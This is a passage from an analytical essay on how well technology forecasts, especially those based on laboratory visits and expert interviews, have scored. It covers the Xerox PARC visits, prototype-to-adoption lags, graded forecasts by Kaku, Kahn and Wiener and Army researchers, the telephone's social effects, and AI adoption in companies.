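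A book extract in Outlook Business offers a plausible explanation. Jobs was not a programmer, and he cared more about what a computer could do for one person than about helping people work together, so he noticed what already interested him. A JTEC-style panel that included a programmer and a network engineer would have been more likely to notice all three ideas. But Jobs's story warrants some caution, because in 1995 he was selling NeXTStep, a software system he presented as finally combining them.

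Raskin's Macintosh project was already planning a graphical screen and a pointing device in the autumn of 1979, before Apple's second visit to Xerox PARC, according to documents cited in Stanford's history. The visits therefore did not give Apple the idea of a graphical computer. In Stanford's *Jef Raskin on PARC and the Macintosh*, Raskin says he arranged for Jobs to see PARC so that Jobs would begin to understand what Raskin was trying to do at Apple. Bill Atkinson was struggling with the display of another Apple computer, the Lisa. According to Hiltzik (2011), in *The truth about Steve Jobs and Xerox PARC*, Atkinson learned from the visit that his problems had a solution and was encouraged to invent his own. A forecaster who sees a working machine in a laboratory can likewise learn that such a machine is possible.

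Steve Jobs said he knew within ten minutes of seeing Xerox's graphical interface in 1979 that every computer would work this way some day. He was right, but he learned much less from the demonstration about when it would happen. Xerox's Star failed, partly because a full installation could cost $250,000, and Apple's Lisa failed too. Windows 95 came out sixteen years after the demonstration. In 1995 Jobs was just as certain that programmers would one day write all software with object-oriented methods, but he allowed that people could argue about how long it would take.

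### The prototypes that stayed in the laboratory

Jobs's ten-minute forecast is famous because it came true. According to Stanford, about 2,000 people saw the Alto in 1975 alone, and hardly anyone remembers what they expected of it. Jim Sachs, who later helped design Apple's mice, recalled that the "cooler engineers" were shown the laser printer while he was stuck with the mouse. Jobs's other forecasts also get less attention. In the interview where he recalled his insight at PARC, he said that the Macintosh, which Apple still sells, would die in another few years.

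Histories of technology have the same survivorship problem, because they follow the ideas that succeeded and leave out the rest. Myers wrote his partly to show that famous commercial products began in university research, which he wanted governments to keep funding. Advocates have used the tire-tracks chart in presentations to Congress, and the Computing Research Association's *Talking Points for the CSTB Tire Tracks Chart* (2015) credits federal investment with "extraordinary payoff". None of this makes the dates wrong, but it explains why the chart has no lines for research that led nowhere. The National Research Council calls its examples illustrative and admits that some public programmes had no clear outcome even after many years. The Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC* notes that many of PARC's ideas never became successful products.

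These works trace successful products back to their origins, so they cannot show what share of prototypes reach general use. To measure that share, a researcher would have to list every project running in a sample of laboratories in, say, 1975, including the dull ones, and follow each for decades.

Even then, some cases would remain unresolved. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* counted back from patents because a paper that no patent has cited may still be cited later. The wait can last decades. Myers dates the original work on virtual reality to between 1965 and 1968, and in 2020 the National Academies described the technology as only starting to be widely used. Anyone assessing it in 2000 would probably have recorded it as a failure.

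Lists of successes also distort the lag. They make the typical lag look too short by leaving out the slowest technologies, which have not yet arrived. Tracing each product to its earliest precursor makes the lag look too long, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Forty prototypes

An illustrative calculation shows how the share and the lag combine. Suppose a visitor sees 40 new prototypes, of which 10%, or four, will ever reach general use. Suppose also that the lag has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve, with a median of 20 years and a sigma (the standard deviation of the logarithm) of 0.5. About two thirds of the successes then take between 12 and 33 years. The expected number in general use after *t* years is

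40 × 0.10 × Φ(ln(*t*/20) / 0.5),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For ten years the last factor is Φ(−1.39), or about 0.083, so the expected number is 0.3. If the prototypes succeed or fail independently, the visitor has only about a 28% chance of seeing even one in general use by then. After thirty years the expected number is 3.2.

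| Median lag | In general use after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 years | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 5 years | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If the median lag is five years, nearly all the successes arrive within the first decade. A lag that short might be realistic for software that runs on machines people already own. AI companies now often release a model within months of training it, though other firms may take much longer to put it to use.

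For a ten-year forecast, the lag before laboratory work reaches general use matters more than the share of work that ever does. Cutting the median lag from 20 years to 5 raises the expected number of developments in general use elevenfold, while raising the share from 10% to 20% doubles it. For a thirty-year forecast the share matters more, because the shorter lag adds only about a quarter to the number and the larger share still doubles it.

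A list of successes can make the lag look shorter than it is. As a rough estimate from the same distribution, a list compiled 25 years after the demonstrations would miss about a third of the eventual successes, and the median lag of those it included would be about 16 years instead of 20.

A visitor may be able to identify which of the 40 are most likely to reach general use, but the overall 10% is a base rate and must come from past cases. He learns much less about the lag, which depends on prices, other products and buyers he has not met. To estimate the lag, he needs the historical record, despite its faults, and a wide margin of error.

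The forecaster can estimate the lag slightly better by asking how old each prototype is. If all 40 prototypes had already been running for ten years without reaching general use, about 1.7 of them would be expected to reach it in the next ten, five times as many as if they were new. The Alto was about six years old when Jobs saw it, and Engelbart's mouse was about fourteen.

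## How well forecasts in information technology have scored

Several people have graded old technology forecasts as right or wrong, and their results for computing range from 3% to over 80% correct. Kaku, who based his forecasts on laboratory visits and interviews, scored lowest, below forecasters who used other methods. The graders used such different rules that comparing the scores directly means little, so Kaku's low score is only weak evidence against expert scanning.

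### Forecasters who relied on interviews

Luu gave Kaku's predictions in *Visions* a score of 3%, or 6% if one prediction that earned half credit gets full credit. He took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia to avoid picking ones that suited his argument. To avoid cherry-picking within the book, he started at the beginning, stopped somewhere in the middle, and graded the predictions he felt able to check. If half a point was worth 3%, he graded about 17 predictions, and the half-credited one was the only one that earned any credit.

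Many of the failures concerned computer chips. Microprocessors did not fall to the tenth of a cent that Kaku had expected by 2020. Many other predictions failed because they assumed nearly free processors and left out the cost of everything around them. Gains in silicon's performance slowed long before 2020 but did not stop then. Kaku had expected silicon to improve at its historical pace until 2020 and then stop, after which progress would require optical, molecular, DNA or quantum computers. Chipmakers now use extreme ultraviolet light to print features much smaller than 100 nanometres, which Kaku thought would require X-rays or electron beams.

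Luu traces these errors partly to extrapolation and partly to Kaku's faith in anything he considered "quantum". Kaku expected fibre optics to survive because they depend on quantum effects, and microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020 because, in his view, they do not. Luu gives him some credit for doubting that Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, would continue smoothly. Most of the other futurists ignored the problem.

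According to Luu, doubts about chip scaling were so common around 2000 that universities taught them to undergraduates, and a few minutes with an expert would have shown how uncertain the future was. Kaku had spent ten years interviewing scientists and seems to have learned from somebody that silicon would run into trouble, but he was far too sure about when that would happen and what would replace it. Luu's account may be partly hindsight, although he says he was reading the industry's roadmaps at the time.

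The physicist Gerard O'Neill based *The Technology Edge* (1983) mainly on interviews with chief executives, and looked about ten years ahead. In an interview about the book, he named the fields in which the United States had to compete or lose its lead: microengineering, robotics, genetic engineering, magnetic flight, family aircraft and space science. Luu calls this a big miss because flight and space mattered much less than O'Neill expected, and because he left out software, which became a mainstay of the American economy. The omission would not lower his percentage of correct predictions, since he made no prediction about software.

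Luu found most of Toffler's predictions too vague to score. Outside his social forecasts, Toffler had what Luu calls an "incredible knack" for stressing trends just before they stopped. One was the speed of travel, which Toffler traced in *Future Shock* from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 800 by 1958 and 18,000 in orbit. He invited readers to imagine this continuing, but airliners today fly no faster than they did when the book came out.

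These cases come closest to testing expert scanning itself, but the test is weak. Luu worked alone, read only part of Kaku's book and graded by strict wording. He also had to decide what counted as one prediction, and he merged the many forecasts that depended on nearly free chips into a single item, which spared Kaku several more failures. But he marked two predictions wrong, one about talking appliances and one about smart homes, cars, televisions, clothes, jewellery and money, while conceding that their direction was good. Full credit for these two and for the half-credited prediction would raise Kaku's score to about 18%, which is still poor but six times the published figure.

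### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

The best-known grading of long-range technology forecasts covers *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. The book grew out of five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank co-founded by Kahn, a nuclear strategist. It listed one hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century. They drew on informed opinion but did not build the list from laboratory tours, so its accuracy is evidence about expert forecasting in general rather than about forecasting from laboratory visits.

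Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to judge all one hundred. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the procedure. Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that has come true.
2. "Okay", a good prediction that has come true.
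3. "Not yet".
4. "Oops", just wrong.
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. Among his nine fields of technology, accuracy was highest in computers and communication, at about 80%. It was below about 50% in every other field.

The judges gave their best rating to the forecast of cheap, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local, for homes and businesses. The next two were "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers. The judges gave their worst ratings to human hibernation for months or days, the use of nuclear explosives in mining and excavation, and cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence.

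Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their forecasts. Kahn and Wiener wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each innovation was very likely by 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser reads this as an expectation that 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations would happen. It could also mean that they considered most of the innovations likely without expecting nearly all of them to happen.

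Muehlhauser inferred how likely the hundred innovations on the first list were meant to be from a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, meaning odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities of about 17% to 83%. If everything on the first list was more likely than everything on the second, each of the hundred must have had a chance above 83%. The inference is reasonable, though it takes a casual phrase about betting rather literally. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

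On Muehlhauser's reading, the list was badly calibrated. If the forecasters gave every item a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. For the forecasts about computers and communication, where about 80% came true, the same confidence gives a score of 0.17. The forecasters were overconfident there too, but much less so.

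Muehlhauser cautions that the 45% is hard to interpret because nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely the same hundred innovations were. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether a correct forecast showed insight or only repeated what most experts already expected. "Pervasive business use of computers," for example, was fairly predictable because large companies already ran their payrolls on computers.

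### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a higher success rate. The authors, who held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, looked for works from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020 and chose five: a news magazine article, a think-tank report, the findings of an Army project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 forecasts, including 33 that O'Hanlon had made, alone or with others. They do not mention laboratory visits in describing any of the five sources, so this study too is about expert forecasting in general.

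Ten senior Army scientists, all with doctorates and decades of experience, judged the forecasts in the fields they knew. Each forecast received at least four assessments, for a total of 637. Assessors could rate a forecast entirely true, entirely false or something in between. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view rather than an average, giving extra weight to those who knew the subject best and to clear published evidence.

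The average accuracy was 76%, or 81% if every forecast that was at least half true counts as correct. Kott and Perconti reached 89% by also counting forecasts that pointed to a promising and active line of research, even if the device did not exist yet. This last measure is very generous, though the National Research Council also holds that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. It makes some sense for a research manager who wants to know whether the money went in a sensible direction, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know what will exist in 2020.

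Accuracy varied a good deal between kinds of technology.

| Category | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 95% |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 94% |
| Command and control | 81% |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 75% |
| Protection | 67% |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 66% |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 50% |

Kott and Perconti group the first three categories as information technologies, which averaged 87%, and the other four as physical technologies, which averaged 65%. If a forecast counts as valid when it was at least half true, 36 of the 38 information forecasts were valid, against 30 of the 43 physical ones. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time. If a forecast must be more than half true to count, that figure rises to about 3.5%, so the evidence for a gap is fairly solid but sensitive to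 the threshold the grader chooses.

The assessors' test was rather easy to satisfy. They counted a forecast as true if a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, anywhere in the developed world. Kott and Perconti defend this rule by arguing that adoption depends on markets and wars, which should be forecast separately. That is reasonable for an army laboratory, but it means that the 76% supports only the claim that forecasters can tell which devices will work. It offers no evidence about how long devices take to come into general use.

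Other choices could have moved the score in either direction. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to judge, and these may have come from the weaker forecasters. They also removed caveats, so a technology described as possible if research went well became one that "will be available". This penalizes careful authors whose forecasts failed. The assessors worked about two years before the deadline, so a few more devices may have arrived in time. Kott and Perconti note that they did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 but that nobody had forecast, though they consider such omissions just as serious as false predictions.

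The assessors and the authors also all worked for the Army, whose laboratories need people to believe that long-term research produces worthwhile results. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, lists reasons why the American military tends to expect too much of new technology, including the planning fallacy, a "can-do" culture, rivalry between the services, and programme managers who exaggerate to win resources. Army assessors might share some of that optimism when they decide whether a prototype works, so grading by outsiders would be a useful check.

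Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, repeated their conclusion for the NATO Defense College, putting accuracy at "76% or better" depending on the definition. This adds little independent support because the headline figure is the same. In an earlier article for a general audience, *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) explained that the forecasts were limited to features and did not cover performance. A forecast that a tank munition will be laser-guided can be true whatever the munition's range and however little armour it can pierce.

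### Forecasts that name a year

Scores fall sharply when the grader checks the timing. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) studied predictions that gave a year for a particular event. Kott and Perconti explain that a forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the stated year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 had to come true between 2007 and 2013. About 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those between ten and twenty years ahead did. The study excluded longer forecasts as outliers.

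These figures are the most relevant so far for a forecaster who wants to put a date on what he has seen in a laboratory, and they are discouraging. Most long forecasts missed, even though the permitted error grows with the horizon and is six years either way for a twenty-year forecast. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters expected events too late as often as too early, so a visitor who suspects his informants of optimism cannot correct their dates just by adding a few years to all of them.

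Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the time horizon and the method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Carie Mullins, a co-author of that study, wrote a related report for the US Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the report found that quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than methods based on opinion. If this second-hand summary is right, it counts against expert scanning, which relies on opinion for its dates unless the forecaster borrows a trend from elsewhere.

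### One prediction under four rules

Whether Kaku's prediction of talking appliances by 2020 counts as correct depends heavily on the scoring rule. By the mid-2010s companies were selling voice-controlled speakers that answered questions and could operate lights and thermostats. Many people had one in 2020, but a lot of refrigerators still didn't talk.

| Rule | What the prediction has to satisfy | Verdict |
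|---|---|---|
| Luu | True as written, including the implied scale | Wrong |
| Albright | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | Probably right |
| Kott and Perconti | Working, on sale or in experimental use by the deadline | Right |
| Fye and colleagues | Event within 30% of the horizon around the stated year | Right if the event is the first popular product |

Only the first verdict came from a grader. The others come from applying the published rules to the same facts. For the last, the horizon from 1997 to 2020 is 23 years, so the event could fall anywhere from 2013 to 2026. A grader who took the event to be talking appliances in most homes might well reach a different verdict.

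Albright's judges gave their best rating to the forecast that homes and businesses worldwide would have cheap, high-capacity communication by 2000. That forecast fails if it is read as strictly as Luu read Kaku's. Most people who were online at home in 2000 used a slow dial-up modem, and most of the world's population was not online. The judges apparently gave credit for the general development, which was well under way, and did not require every detail to be correct.

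Broad wording is probably the main reason one grader can report 3% and another 80%. Kahn and Wiener's items are mostly short phrases that name a technology without specifying its price or extent. Kaku tended to make lists, which are true only if every item is true. Suppose each of his six smart products, from homes to money, had an independent 80% chance of becoming common. A grader who marked them separately would expect a score of 80%, but the chance that all six came true would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

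In 1949, *Popular Mechanics* wrote that computers in the future would weigh no more than 1.5 tons, TechRadar recalls. A lenient grader would mark this forecast right because nearly all computers weigh less, while a strict one could mark it wrong because the supercomputer Jaguar weighed almost 200 tons. Neither grade would show that the magazine had hugely underestimated the change.

Scores also depend on who judges the forecasts. Albright's eight panellists disagreed widely about how many of the hundred innovations had occurred. They agreed most on plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasting to homes, and least on ambiguous ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. One grader can also score the same list very differently depending on the standard used. Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for his 2004 predictions as written, and between 7 and 8 for getting the direction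 right. The gap can be wider when a grader has an interest in the result. Peter Diamandis, a business associate of Kurzweil, credited him with 86% accuracy, but Luu counted 7% when he checked the Wikipedia list cited for this claim.

Finally, a forecaster can raise his score by choosing safe questions. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets, and Luu observes that Caplan usually bets against other people's rash predictions. This record shows excellent judgment, but such bets would almost never include an early forecast of a major new technology. Kaku attempted something much harder by filling a book with predictions of major changes. A fair comparison would account for the difficulty of each prediction, which Albright, Luu, and Kott and Perconti did not do.

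Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a study that did rate the difficulty of predictions. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, his article on the results, gives hit rates of 44% for Isaac Asimov, 47% for Arthur C. Clarke and 32% for Robert Heinlein on predictions at least thirty years ahead. Karnofsky thinks rates of 40 to 50% on interesting predictions show real foresight, even if past futurists were overconfident. Luu objects that Karnofsky left near misses out of the calculation and that the graders credited statements too vague to be false. The first objection changes little, because counting every near miss and ambiguous case as wrong would lower the three rates only to 35%, 40% and 28%. The second is more serious, since one of the "unambiguously right" predictions was a series of questions about computers in sport.

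### Why computing did better

Albright, Kott and Perconti, and Fye and colleagues all found that forecasts about computing or information did better than others. The pattern is probably real, because the three studies judged different forecasts by different rules. Fye and colleagues wrote that their data could not explain it.

Wording may again explain part of the difference between the scores for information and physical technologies. One of the information forecasts that Kott and Perconti graded was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. One of the physical forecasts was that an airframe would carry a light combat vehicle, with its crew inside, at up to 200 kilometres an hour over distances of more than 1,500 kilometres. The physical forecast could fail in many more ways. Disagreement among the sources also lowered the score of the lowest category, weapons for targets in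 direct view. Four of its nine forecasts form two pairs that more or less contradict each other. For example, one forecast was that aircraft would have electromagnetic guns, and another was that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles would. Such a pair will score about 50% however predictable the technology is. But without those four forecasts, the average for physical technologies would rise only from 65% to about 67%.

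Another possible reason is that computing faces fewer physical and regulatory barriers. A company that wanted a computer needed only the money and space for it. The failed forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list fit this explanation quite well. Nobody knew how to make humans hibernate, and although nuclear explosives could move earth, fallout and public opposition made excavating with them unacceptable.

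Regulation cannot fully explain the gap, because Kott and Perconti asked only whether a system worked and still found a large one. Their categories also don't support a simple contrast between information and physical technology. Four of the eight forecasts in cyber and electronic warfare concerned physical machines with demanding power supplies, such as electromagnetic pulse weapons, microwave beams and high-power jammers, yet the category scored 94%.

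Albright attributes the success of these forecasts to trends that anyone could see by 1967, when the capabilities of computers and communications had been rising steadily and their costs falling. A steady trend does not seem to be enough, though, because forecasts about guns and tanks did less well despite a steady trend in weapons. Kott calculated that the energy a direct-fire weapon system can deliver, relative to its weight and per unit of time, has doubled about every 15 years since the 1830s.

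The speed of progress may explain the difference. Suppose an application needs ten times the performance that the forecaster assumed, which takes about 3.3 more doublings. If performance doubles every two years, the application arrives less than seven years late, and a forecast for the end of the century may still come true. If performance doubles every 15 years, the application arrives about fifty years late. When progress is fast, a large mistake about how hard a problem is therefore causes a smaller error in the forecast date. This would particularly help visitors to computing laboratories, who often misjudge how hard problems are.

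When a trend is fast, its size is much harder to forecast than its direction, because any error in the growth rate compounds. If a forecaster expects performance to double every two years but it doubles every three, it grows about 200-fold over 23 years instead of nearly 2,900-fold. Kaku's forecasts of chip prices failed in this way. He had the direction right, but the figures he gave for each decade were wrong.

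Forecasters may get a trend right and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Patrick Dixon, who had the best score among Luu's futurists at 10%, correctly expected phone lines to become much cheaper, but wrongly concluded that by 2005 people would have a huge number of them in their homes.

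## Why social effects are harder to foresee than the technology

The fourth premise of expert scanning is that a visitor can infer a technology's spread and effects from what he has seen. It failed in Dixon's mistake about phone lines, and other forecasters have had the same trouble. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found forecasts of effects significantly less accurate than forecasts of technological change. *Future Shock* is a good test of the premise because Toffler's main subject was society and he had questioned hundreds of people about it. Three of its social forecasts are clear enough to compare with what happened.

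### Toffler's forecasts about society

Toffler devoted a chapter to his prediction that what he called "ad-hocracy" would replace bureaucracy in companies and governments some time between 1995 and 2020. The reference publisher EBSCO describes ad-hocracy as a more flexible and responsive system of organisation. Toffler expected orders from the top to disappear because events would move too fast for them, and he thought employees would no longer need to fear becoming cogs. Luu finds that some companies do have less top-down direction than people in 1970 would have expected. But many have more, because technology lets employers watch their staff more closely than ever.

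Toffler could have learned from his interviews with businessmen that some firms already used temporary project teams and that managers found their own hierarchies slow, but the interviews could not have shown him what managers would do with better information technology. Fast communication lets a team act without waiting for orders, but it also lets head office check on everyone. Companies chose between these uses over the following decades, and a laboratory in the 1960s had no evidence of what they would choose.

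The forecast about the oceans failed more clearly. Toffler expected people to colonise them "long before the arrival of A.D. 2000", but only a few divers and researchers have ever lived under the sea. His informants could truthfully have told him that it was possible, since by 1970 French and American divers had spent weeks at a time in underwater habitats. The forecast would also have passed Kaku's later rule that a prototype must exist. But ocean engineers had no special knowledge of whether families would want to live on the sea floor when a house on land was far cheaper.

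Toffler's third forecast was mass disorientation. He called future shock "a real sickness from which increasingly large numbers already suffer", so this was a claim about 1970 as well as about the future. Slaughter (2001) lists the remedies Toffler proposed, which included counselling, halfway houses and "enclaves of the past". Psychiatrists and physicians could have described patients whom change had upset, but they mostly meet people who are unwell, so they could not have told him how common the condition was in the population or whether it was spreading. To find out, he needed the same survey, repeated over years, in places that were changing quickly and places that were not.

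Luu assumes that future shock did not happen in the areas where technology developed fastest, and refers readers to an essay by Venkatesh Rao for the reason. One likely explanation is that people can often put off buying a new device until it seems ordinary. Still, many people complain that life changes too fast, and a defender of Toffler could count each of them as evidence for his prediction. The magazine strategy+business called Toffler "less a reliable prophet than a brilliant synthesist", which seems fair.

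The Tofflers may have done better on a narrower question. Khanna, an admirer, repeats the claim that they told AT&T it would have to break up, a decade before the US government forced it to. According to Elon University, the Justice Department filed its antitrust suit in 1974 and the break-up came in 1984, so the advice would date from about the time the suit began. If the story is right, it shows that interviews are useful when insiders know a lot about the question, as people at AT&T did about the company's legal troubles. Nobody had such knowledge of the future of bureaucracy in general.

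### Right about the terminals, wrong about the calls

A forecaster can get every technical step right and still reach a false conclusion. Benedict Evans, in *Asking the wrong questions*, takes apart an example from a 1990 report by TeleGeography, a telecommunications research firm. The argument ran as follows:

1. Homes will have computers, or "multi-media terminals".
2. A network will connect them.
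3. They will send data across national borders.
4. International circuit-switched calls will therefore increase.
5. This traffic will have to fit the rules by which state telephone monopolies charge each other for international voice calls.

Homes did get networked computers that exchange data with other countries. But the data travels over the internet in small packets that share the lines with other traffic, rather than in circuit-switched calls, for which the network reserves a path until the parties hang up. Evans points out that telephone calls now travel over the internet too.

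The inference had some basis, since many households in the 1990s reached the internet by having a modem dial a local number, and time spent on local calls probably rose for some years. But the data then crossed borders as packets, and users paid no more to reach a computer in Japan than one in the next town. Evans blames the framing, because asking about new uses for the telephone network assumes that the network will carry the new traffic.

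A visitor to the right laboratory in 1990 could have watched researchers exchange packets with colleagues abroad and learned that there was an alternative to the telephone companies' system of carrying calls and charging for them. But the visitor could not have found out there that the alternative would displace that whole system, because this depended on prices, regulators and what millions of subscribers chose to buy.

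Evans found a similar failure of foresight in his own family. His grandfather, the science fiction writer Will Jenkins, published a story in 1946 about a global computer network that gives people information before they ask for it. Yet in the 1950s he could not imagine why his daughter wanted a job.

### Who foresaw the effects of the telephone

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, systematically studied what people had expected the telephone to do to society. They thought it would strengthen democracy, draw people out of the cities, help criminals, reduce loneliness, spoil the art of writing and bring world peace.

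Pool found it hard to say why some of the forecasters did well and others badly. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) reports his clearest finding, that the best forecasts came from people who analysed the technology and its market together. Few did this. Most wrote about when the technology would be available, how people might use it, what side effects would follow and which social goals it would serve, without asking who would pay for it.

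Alexander Graham Bell came close to Pool's ideal. He understood the device, and in 1878 he wrote to the organisers of a new telephone company about its direction. The University of Houston credits him with predicting that people would use the telephone socially. By contrast, the forecasts that the telephone would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from the system's developers or experts in law enforcement.

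Technical knowledge alone was not enough to foresee social effects. In 1891 the AT&T engineer John J. Carty correctly foresaw telephony without wires, but he also expected a world telephone system to make a common language necessary and to unite humanity in "one brotherhood". Considering the market did not help either if the forecaster treated it as fixed. William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, argued in 1878 that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had so many messengers and errand boys. He considered costs and habits, as Pool would have wished, but only those of his own time.

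The telephone industry itself misjudged what its customers wanted. Fischer (1990) shows in *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité* that the telephone's promoters saw it as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed that people would use it in the same way. Companies told subscribers to be businesslike. Smithsonian Magazine reports that one manager surveyed calls in 1909, found that 30% were "idle gossip" lasting 7.5 minutes on average, and disapproved. The companies did not accept sociable calls until the 1920s.

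Interviews with practitioners can miss how people will use a technology. An interviewer who toured telephone companies in 1900 would have been told by well-informed people that the telephone was for business. He would have learned more by counting calls, as one manager did, because customers were already showing what they wanted.

Elon University observes that people expected almost exactly the same effects from the telephone as they later did from the internet. Book and Frontani catalogued 244 press predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995 and likewise found many about democracy, global relationships and the economy. Because people expected such similar effects from two technologies a century apart, their predictions probably owed more to general hopes and fears than to knowledge of either technology.

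The social effects of a technology are hard to establish even in hindsight. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* quotes Pool's remark that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". One example is the forecast that the telephone would draw people out of the cities. Varnelis describes how the telephone first helped to fill city centres with offices, where management and sales staff stayed. Later, suburbs and secondary business districts drew activity away from those centres. The forecast might therefore have looked wrong in 1925 and right in 1975, and even then a grader might not have known how much of the change was due to the telephone.

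In *What Next?*, Etheredge (1997) recalls Pool's bold forecast that new communications policy would begin to change the nation-state, megacities and large hierarchical bureaucracies. Pool's hopes for bureaucracy were much like Toffler's, but bureaucracies have so far survived.

### What a laboratory leaves out

A technology's effects depend on prices, rules and habits, and on whatever else people have to build before they can use it. A visitor to a laboratory sees very little of this.

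Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* recounts a 1946 prediction by the sociologist William Ogburn that aviation would slightly reduce the number of births. Some families had put off having children to afford a car, and he thought others would do the same for an aircraft. His prediction depended on ordinary families buying aircraft, but hardly any did because of the price. Inspecting an aeroplane could have shown that it flew well, but not that so few families would buy one.

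Rules and politics can also block the expected effects. In the 1920s Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, promoted Giant Power, a scheme to carry electricity to small cities and rural communities. He expected it to transform society as much as the British Industrial Revolution had. Various interests opposed the scheme and it never went ahead, according to Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*.

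The need for further investment can slow a technology for decades. The columnist Robert Samuelson, quoted by Elon University, noted in 1993 that almost no American household had a television in 1945 and about 86% had one by 1960. The telephone had reached only 40% of households by 1940, 64 years after Bell invented it. This comparison overstates the difference, because engineers had been demonstrating television since the 1920s. But the telephone did spread more slowly, because a telephone company had to run a wire to every house and its first subscribers had few people to call. A television buyer needed only a set and a transmitter within range.

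Forecasters also tend to assume that a new technology will replace the old one, when it can instead increase demand for it. Supporters and opponents of the railways alike expected them to replace horses. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* reports that the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905, because the railways helped the economy grow and horses were still needed to carry goods to the station. A visitor to a locomotive works would have seen that an engine could easily outpull a horse, and would probably have concluded, wrongly, that Britain would soon need fewer horses.

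Forecasters can misjudge a service's future even when it already has paying customers. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary that let subscribers hear news and stock prices by day and concerts in the evening. It eventually had more than six thousand subscribers, but radio later offered much the same service without a wire to each listener.

Social effects are sometimes easier to foresee than the technology. A 1982 report, later reviewed by the Pew Research Center, predicted that teletext and videotex, two early ways of sending information to a screen at home, would be fairly widespread by 1998. Neither took off, mainly because they were slow and lacked common standards. But the report also predicted that people would use them for messages, shopping and finding information, and that more work would move into the home. This is a good description of the internet, which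 about a quarter of Americans were using by 1998. The report was right about what people wanted to do. Forecasters can learn about such wants by observing ordinary life, and wants tend to change more slowly than machines.

### AI in companies

Artificial intelligence is a current example. A visitor to an AI company can watch a system write a program in minutes, but he cannot see the work that people still have to do afterwards to test it, review it and find users who want it.

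A calculation with invented figures shows how a large gain in coding can become a small gain in releases. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work on a release, and that testing, reviewing and deciding what to build make up the other 64%. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the number of releases grows by a factor of

1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.30,

or 30%. The gain would be larger in a firm where coding took up more of the work. But on these numbers even instantaneous coding would raise releases by no more than 56%, whatever individual developers gained in speed.

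A laboratory visit does not show how fast companies will adopt AI, and even a survey of companies leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% after another four years and eight months. If it followed the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow, it would get there about sixteen months sooner. Two readings would be weak evidence for either forecast, and a count of firms does not measure how heavily each one uses AI.

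Optimists can reply that both examples assume systems that need close human supervision. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, could take over much of the testing and reviewing as well once they need less supervision. In the coding example, halving the other 64% of the work would raise the gain in releases from 30% to about 123%. Output could then grow slowly for years and suddenly speed up, making forecasts extrapolated from the slow years badly wrong. The spread of television shows that adoption can be fast when few obstacles remain.

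The reply is strongest where supervision is the main obstacle, as it may well be in software, where a company can test and release a program without building anything new. It is less convincing for a hospital or a bank, which would still need permission from regulators and someone to take responsibility for mistakes. It also doesn't solve the problem of demand, since people may not want a program even if an agent can test and release it without help.

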